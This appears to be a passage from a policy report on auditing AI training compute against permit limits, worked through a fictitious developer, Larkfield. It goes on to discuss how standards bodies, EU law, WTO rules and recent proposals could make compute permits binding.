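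| Performance counters | Chip's firmware | Operations performed | The owner may be able to alter the readings |
| Rerun segments | Assessor and holder together | Whether the declared training produces the saved copies | They cover only a sample |

Each day, the holder and operator would send the issuer a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents but would make it hard for either company to rewrite a log later. The assessor would choose samples only after receiving the fingerprints.

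Larkfield's chips are in 2,500 servers. If somebody has altered 5% of them, inspecting 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. The assessor would also rerun 30 of 1,000 training segments, as described earlier. Random samples could miss a false join between segments from two different runs, so the assessor should apply a quick test to every join.

The sample must also include work outside the permit, because Larkfield could hide extra training by exaggerating how much computing its other jobs needed. It might declare the same job twice or submit a program containing calculations that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues recommend looking for duplicates and for code that does nothing useful.

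The assessor would need to enter the site at short notice, read the meters and job records, see the rerun results and interview engineers in private. An engineer could read the declared training code on a supervised computer and tell the assessor whether it matched the real work, without the assessor seeing the code.

The standard must also set out how to judge a discrepancy. Suppose the assessor's best estimate is $M$, its uncertainty is $u$ and the limit is $L$:

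- If $M(1+u) \le L$, the run conforms.
- If $M(1-u) > L$, the holder has exceeded the limit.
- Otherwise, the result is unresolved.

The strict rule described earlier would allow a claim of conformity only in the first case. Penalising every other holder would be unfair, because some would have stayed within the limit. But an unresolved result should not simply be accepted either, or developers would benefit from poor measurement. The permit should set a maximum value for $u$, and a holder that prevents the assessor from meeting it should fail for that reason alone.

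For unresolved cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that the assessor first ask for clarification. The assessor could then take larger samples and, if necessary, ask for access that an ordinary audit would not allow. In an extreme case, the authority could order the chips switched off while it investigated.

### A disputed total

Larkfield finishes its run and declares $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 10% below its limit. The operator's records show that 20,000 chips ran for 174 days, or about 84 million chip-hours. Power readings and a sample of chip counters suggest an average utilisation of 40%:

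$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (174 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Larkfield's total would imply 30% utilisation, which is also quite normal. The result depends on how accurate the assessor's estimate is. The table treats Larkfield's own figure as exact.

| Uncertainty | Possible total, in units of $10^{26}$ FLOP | Do the records contradict Larkfield's total? | Do they show a breach? |
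|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.84 to 1.56 | No | No |
| 20% | 0.96 to 1.44 | Yes | No |
| 15% | 1.02 to 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 1.14 to 1.26 | Yes | Yes |

The estimate shows a breach only if its uncertainty is below about 17%. Newkirk and colleagues' error of 11.4% seems good enough, but it is an average, so many individual errors are larger. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the margin that covers 95% of them is

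$$1.96 \times \frac{11.4\%}{0.80} \approx 28\%.$$

With that margin, the total could be as low as $0.86 \times 10^{26}$, and the assessor could not show from power readings alone that Larkfield had done anything wrong. Metering more servers wouldn't help much if the assessor used the same inaccurate conversion for all of them.

Another approach is to assume that Larkfield trained efficiently. At 50% utilisation, its declared run would need 50 million chip-hours, leaving about 40% of the recorded chip-hours unexplained. Slow software may account for the gap, and Baker and colleagues, who describe this method, acknowledge that it can raise false alarms about honest developers.

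The assessor therefore asks for an explanation and reruns 30 segments on metered servers of the same type. Suppose the reruns reduce the uncertainty to 5% and show that the chips perform 1.25 operations for every one Larkfield declared, because of recomputation. That ratio is plausible, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a run declared as $10^{25}$ FLOP takes $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ on the chips.

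Counting recomputation raises Larkfield's total to $1.125 \times 10^{26}$. Job records show that chip failures wasted another $0.05 \times 10^{26}$, which brings the total to $1.175 \times 10^{26}$. This is within the assessor's range of $1.14 \times 10^{26}$ to $1.26 \times 10^{26}$, so the records now agree.

Larkfield has still broken the terms of its permit, because the permit covers every operation the chips perform and even the lowest possible total is 14% over the limit. If the permit left out recomputation, as the European Commission's guidelines do, the same run would count as about $0.94 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, including the wasted work, and would be within the limit. Larkfield may have made an honest mistake about the counting rule, which is a good reason for reducing the penalty but not for changing the finding that it broke the permit.

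A separate secret run could also go unnoticed within the remaining uncertainty. Five per cent of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is more than half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Levels of conformity

A standard could be useful before permit chips exist if it defined several levels of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks to a few months. The next level requires extensive internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. A standard could similarly define four levels for compute claims.

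| Level | Evidence | Target uncertainty | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed declaration | The holder signs its total, method and uncertainty | 30% | Now |
| 2. Matched records | The operator's chip-hours and utilisation figures support the declaration | 20% | Now, where operators cooperate |
| 3. Metered and sampled | Sealed meters and rerun segments support the declaration | 5–10% | After pilot projects |
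| 4. Attested hardware | Chips sign their own counts | 1% | Probably the 2030s |

At level 1, the strict rule would leave almost a quarter of a holder's allowance unusable. Better evidence would let the holder use more of it, which gives developers a reason to pay for meters.

Level 4 could use a design from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A secure processor beside each AI chip would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. An assessor could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add them up without counting anything twice. Power meters measure everything a server does, but receipts would show how much compute went into a particular model. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could help show which chips had worked together.

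The levels fit the neutrality rule because they describe the evidence, not who checks it. For level 3, the standard could require meters that the operator cannot alter without detection, and leave a law or certification scheme to choose the assessor. Every certificate and public claim should have to state its level, because otherwise a developer with a signed declaration could advertise the same conformity as one that had let inspectors seal meters in its data centre.

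### Which committees could write it

Dividing the standard into parts would prevent a dispute over security from delaying the counting rule.

| Part | Lead committee | Who else should take part |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, counting rule, permit fields and incident data | SC 42 | SC 38 for cloud computing |
| Signatures, protected logs, secure meters and attestation | SC 27 | SC 39 for data centres |
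| Audit method and decision rule | SC 42 and SC 27, in a joint working group | CASCO |
| Competence of assessors | CASCO, with SC 42 | SC 27 |

ISO/IEC's proposed framework for describing AI systems could supply some of the wording on purpose and boundaries. But a permit describes a planned training run, before the model exists, so SC 42 would have to write that description from scratch.

### Whether to write it now

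The best argument against starting now is that little of the measurement science is ready. Kimpson tested one chip, Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power readings, and nobody has tried either method in a frontier data centre. Manufacturers might build meters to fit an early standard, and the committee would then be reluctant to change it. The counting rule could also become outdated if developers get more of their progress from computing done after training.

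Wasi and colleagues answer this kind of objection by proposing standards in separate modules, each with its own versions. They add that delay also causes problems, because developers have to adapt the same system to each country's rules. Their argument is convincing for the permit fields and the counting rule, which a committee could revise easily, but much less so for meters that companies have installed in thousands of servers. The first edition should therefore state how accurate a meter must be and leave measurement methods to a separate guidance document.

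A weak standard could also protect developers from stronger rules. Companies would have a lot of influence over the text and might support a standard they could meet at level 1. They could then tell legislators that an international solution already existed. Publishing the level and uncertainty would make this harder, but no drafting rule can stop a government from accepting level 1 for every run.

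Better algorithms might make a compute limit useless even if the audit is perfect. Baker and colleagues accept that verifying a compute total does not show that the rule deals with the risk. The standard should therefore require every conformity statement to say that it covers compute and not safety.

Another objection is that the permit format might have no users, because ISO and the IEC cannot issue permits and no government currently requires one for training a model. Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries, while each country's regulators would oversee its companies. A permit standard could give that organisation a common test, but the organisation does not exist.

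The EU and California could now use a common counting rule and audit method for their existing thresholds, without adopting permits. SC 42 should write those parts first, as a technical specification, and put the permit fields in an optional annex. It should wait on level 4 and on any rule about who holds the keys to a chip.

Pilot audits could show whether the standard was useful. Reasonable criteria would be:

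- Two teams working separately from the same records reach totals within 5% of each other and give the same verdict.
- When a test team hides a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP at a site that uses about $10^{26}$, auditors find it in at least nine out of ten trials.
- No more than one honest run in 20 remains unresolved after further investigation.
- The audit uses less than 5% of the compute of the run that it checks.
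- Specialists who see everything the assessor took off site cannot work out the model's design.
- Two governments with different limits can use the same records.

The hidden run is the most important test. If auditors regularly missed it, the committee should withdraw level 3, even if companies had already paid for the meters.

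## How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Developers could ignore a method for counting compute even if SC 42 published it and every pilot audit succeeded. They would need a reason to use it, such as a law, a customer's demand or the terms of an insurance policy.

| Route | Who has to comply | What a developer risks by ignoring the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires the standard | Everyone the law covers | A fine or a ban |
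| A law accepts the standard as evidence | Nobody | Having to prove compliance in another way |
| Public procurement | Companies that want the government's business | Losing the sale |
| Private contract | The companies that signed it | A lawsuit or the end of the contract |
| Insurance | Policyholders | A higher premium or no cover |

### Laws, purchases, contracts and insurance

A legislature that requires a standard has to decide which edition it means. A dated reference names one edition, so the law stays the same when the committee revises the text. An undated reference means the latest edition, so national standards bodies can change the law without a vote in parliament. A dated reference would be safer for a counting rule, because changing what counts can put a developer over its limit, as including recomputation did in the fictitious Larkfield example.

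Governments can make a standard binding on their suppliers through procurement, without a new law. The EU, the United States and Japan have signed an agreement that directs government buyers to base technical specifications on international standards where these exist. A government could ask every AI supplier for a compute total backed by its data-centre operator's records. This would cover most frontier developers, but not one that kept its best model for its own use.

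A data-centre operator could write the counting rule into Larkfield's rental contract. But the two companies could agree to drop the clause, and the public would have no say.

Insurers have promoted technical standards before. In the 1890s they backed a Chicago laboratory, now called UL, that tested electrical equipment, because they were paying for the fires that faulty equipment caused. The many fires also gave them data on the risk. Nobody has comparable data on disasters caused by frontier AI, and the losses could exceed what any insurer could pay, so insurance will probably influence ordinary AI products more than large training runs. A court could also treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, even if the developer in the case had never agreed to follow it.

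### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU's AI Act accepts standards as evidence. It sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and European standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three European standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which covers telecommunications.
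2. A committee drafts the standard.
3. The Commission reviews the result.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's official record of its laws.

CEN and CENELEC set up the drafting committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's May 2023 request covered only the rules for high-risk systems.

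Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a system that meets it has a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that the system complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The presumption covers only those requirements, so meeting a standard on logging would not help a developer show that its data was good enough. Developers can prove compliance in another way, but this is likely to take more work and leave them less certain of the result.

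The presumption can also reduce outside checking. Developers of most high-risk systems that aren't part of regulated products assess their own compliance. The developer of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can assess its own compliance only if it fully applies the cited standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which CEN describes as an assessor designated by a national authority.

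Separate rules apply to the large general-purpose models that compute permits would cover. Their developers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission considers adequate. A harmonised standard would give them a presumption of conformity, but the European Union says in its July 2026 amendments to the Act that such codes do not.

A rule for counting compute could enter EU law more directly. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute and energy used in training, and the AI Act lets the Commission specify how to measure both. The Commission could base those rules on an SC 42 text, and developers would then have to follow them.

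### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Although Europe has adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001, the Commission and JTC 21 did not consider it sufficient to meet this requirement, because the standard leaves companies to make choices that the Act makes for them.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
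| Scope | Activities the company chooses | Every high-risk system the company provides |
| Acceptable risk | The company sets its own criteria | The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Contents | The company can leave out controls if it justifies this | The system must include 13 listed elements |
| Serious incidents | The company decides how to report them, subject to other laws | The company needs procedures for reporting them to the authorities |

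JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith calls it "home-grown" and explains that "quality" here means compliance. In ordinary quality management, the word has more to do with satisfying customers, but an employer might be satisfied with a recruitment tool that illegally rejects older applicants.

EN 18286 covers governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, took part from the start (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*).

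The ICC had warned that separate European standards could overlap with ISO's and fragment the market. They do create extra work, since a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate now has a second standard to follow if it sells high-risk systems in Europe. But if the EU had cited ISO/IEC 42001 instead, companies could have gained legal protection by meeting risk criteria they had set themselves.

### Late standards and later rules

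The standards were originally due in April 2025. That October, with JTC 21 well behind, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry was positive, and to deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. It saves time, but a standard could give companies legal protection before experts' objections to it are answered.

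EN 18286 went out for enquiry that autumn. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It was the first harmonised standard for the Act and came almost three and a half years after the Commission's request.

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The July amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union blames the delay on slow preparations by national authorities and on the lateness of the standards, even though using them is voluntary.

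A permit law could have the same problem. If permits became compulsory only when the standard was ready, a company or country that opposed them could delay the law by raising objections in committee. It would be better to set the start date in the law and give the regulator a simple counting rule to use until the standard is ready.

When standards are missing, the European Commission can adopt its own common specifications as a fallback. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, recommends using them only in exceptional cases and with better safeguards for transparency.

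In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would set clearer deadlines for standards and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would also allow more use of outside technical specifications and let companies use interim documents to support claims of conformity. An ISO/IEC technical specification on counting compute might qualify. Parliament and the EU's governments still have to agree to the proposal.

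The EU is under pressure to develop AI standards more openly as well as faster. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### ISO/IEC 42006 in Europe

Europe can adopt an ISO/IEC standard without giving it legal effect. From 11 August to 10 October 2026, national bodies held a public enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certification bodies. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) lists a formal vote as the next stage. If the vote succeeds, CEN's members will have to publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

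Adoption would help accreditation bodies across Europe judge certifiers by the same rules. It would not turn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into proof of compliance with Article 17, because only a citation in the Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 could adopt SC 42's counting rule in the same way, but the Commission would still have to decide whether to give it a role in the law.

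### Free access to standards cited in law

Citizens may have to pay to read an ISO standard even when a law depends on it. The EU's highest court has ruled against this twice.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that two non-profit organisations should have access to standards on toy safety. Its press release, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024), explains that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. The standards organisations pointed out that the Court had not questioned their copyright (CEN-CENELEC, 2024).

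The second case, decided on 21 April 2026, is closer to compute permits. EU law limits certain emissions from cigarettes and refers to ISO standards for how to measure them. A Dutch foundation that works to prevent youth smoking wanted the authorities to enforce the limits. It argued that the ISO method gives readings that are too low, because smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny air holes in the filter that stay open in the testing machine. According to IBF Solutions, the Court ruled that people must have free access to standards that an EU directive refers to in this way.

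A compute limit would depend just as much on how compute is measured. If the counting rule left out compute used for recomputation or synthetic data, outsiders would need to read the rule to understand what the limit allowed.

*ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reports that ISO may have to make many standards free to access and that the EU would be responsible for the costs. *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) stresses that copyright remains intact. The Commission's October proposal would create free repositories for standards developed under EU law.

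ISO and the IEC are less willing to have their standards disclosed. They sued the European Commission in December 2024, arguing that it had failed to consult them about requests for access to their standards and had not considered whether disclosure would harm international relations (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). They earn money by selling standards, so they might resist having a counting rule cited unless the EU paid for access.

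### International trade rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can give a standard force in countries whose laws never mention it. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers compulsory rules about a product's characteristics or related production methods. A country making such a rule must base it on any relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim.

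Peru relied on this in a dispute with the EU about sardines. The EU reserved the name for a species found mainly in European waters, while an international food standard let sellers use it for other species with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002.

A rule that follows the international standard is also easier for a country to defend. If the rule has a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security, a WTO panel will presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If a country departs from the standard and its rule could significantly affect trade, it has to notify other members and consider their comments.

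The source of the standard also matters. In 2012, in a dispute about "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body decided that a group countries could join only by invitation did not count as an international standards body. SC 42 is open to national bodies worldwide, so its counting rule would probably qualify. A method written by the 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration probably would not, unless SC 42 later adopted it.

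If a country complained to the WTO that EN 18286 departs from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for protecting people's rights because it lets companies choose their own risk criteria. The argument seems reasonable, but no WTO panel has considered it.

Countries can also invoke security exceptions. The WTO's main agreement on goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The agreement on services has a similar exception. The United States says each country can decide for itself when the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in Ukraine's case against Russia, and said it could check whether there was an emergency. But the panel left countries a lot of freedom to choose their response, and Russia won the case.

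A country that loses a WTO case may not have to change anything, because it can block the ruling by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019.

### Permits as a condition of market access

Suppose a country bans the sale of any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP unless the developer had a permit from a government that the country recognises.

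Larkfield sells its coding assistant over the internet, so a WTO panel would probably treat it as a service. The duty to use international standards applies to goods. For services, a country's obligations depend partly on which sectors it has agreed to open to foreign companies. If Larkfield's model were built into an imported robot, the rules for goods would apply, but lawyers could still dispute whether training compute is closely enough related to the robot's characteristics.

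A country's safest policy would be to use SC 42's counting rule and treat domestic and foreign developers alike. The country would still have to justify its limit, because the standard would not set one. It would also need a good reason to reject another government's audits if they followed the same method. If it refused every developer from a rival country, it would almost certainly have to rely on a security exception.

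Nobody can get advance permission for a training run that has already finished, so the country could apply the rule only to runs that start after a certain date. For older models, it could accept an audited compute total and safety tests instead.

The effect would also depend on the size of the market. Larkfield might get a permit to keep its customers in the EU, but it could leave a small country instead. A proposal by Trager and colleagues would combine many markets. An international body would certify countries' AI regulation, and participating countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting chips to those countries. Such a system would very likely draw a WTO complaint.

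### Who might require permits

The most detailed proposal from an AI company's leader is Dario Amodei's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls for US legislation that would:

- make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory;
- put evaluators inside the leading companies;
- let the government block risky training;
- require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

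The power to block training would be close to a permit system. The main difference would be whether a developer had to wait for approval or could start unless the government objected. Amodei opposes a general pause.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is a less specific request than a licensing law.

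Proposals for an international agency go further. Al Ramiah and colleagues take the inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons as models for a system that could stop training runs above a compute threshold. They compare it to taxation, in which a government writes the tax code, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for evasion. Similarly, an agreement would set the compute limit, suppliers would refuse to provide more, and inspectors would check the records. Unlike a tax authority, which has power over its taxpayers, an agency would depend on governments letting its inspectors in. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the political will and some of the technology may not exist yet.

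Governments are still at the stage of general statements. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Brussels was also considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

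These proposals would need different things from a technical standard.

| Proposal | What the standard would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Amodei's legislation | A format for compute estimates before training, a test for "much stronger", and a record of when a model first helps with research |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | A way to measure how much research AI systems do and how much compute they use for it |
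| An international agency | A counting rule, a chip register and audit methods that rival governments accept |
| US–China talks | A shared format for incident reports and testable clauses on human control |

The waiting period would be especially hard to write into a standard. A committee could define "much stronger" as trained with four times as much compute, but a developer with better algorithms could then build a much stronger model without waiting. Capability tests would fit the rule's purpose better, but developers and regulators would have to agree on which tests to use and how large an improvement counts as "much stronger". The rule would also need to define "helps", because engineers might use a new model to fix a few lines of code long before they let it run experiments.

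### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing a leading company of wanting rules that will keep out its competitors. His accusation also matters politically, because a bill would normally need Trump's signature to become law.

This objection has some merit. Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would change less there than at a company without any. Audits also have fixed costs. If an audit cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 10% to a $50 million one. Leading developers could also influence a counting rule to favor the measurement tools they already use.

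The government could block Anthropic's training, and a waiting period would set back the company with the strongest model the most. Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. A critic could see that as rivals agreeing to protect their position. A more charitable explanation is that each would slow down only if the others had to as well.

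The details of the law would settle much of this argument. A high compute threshold would exempt small developers, and any levy to fund audits could rise with the size of the training run. The rule for counting compute should be free to read, and the standard's editors should not work for the companies being audited.

Another objection is that US rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. This objection is stronger against a long pause than against a wait of 60 to 90 days, but repeated waits would add up. Campaigners for a pause object instead that three months is too short to find out whether a new model is safe. An audited compute total cannot settle that disagreement, but it could show each government whether the other side's declared training runs had stayed within an agreed limit.
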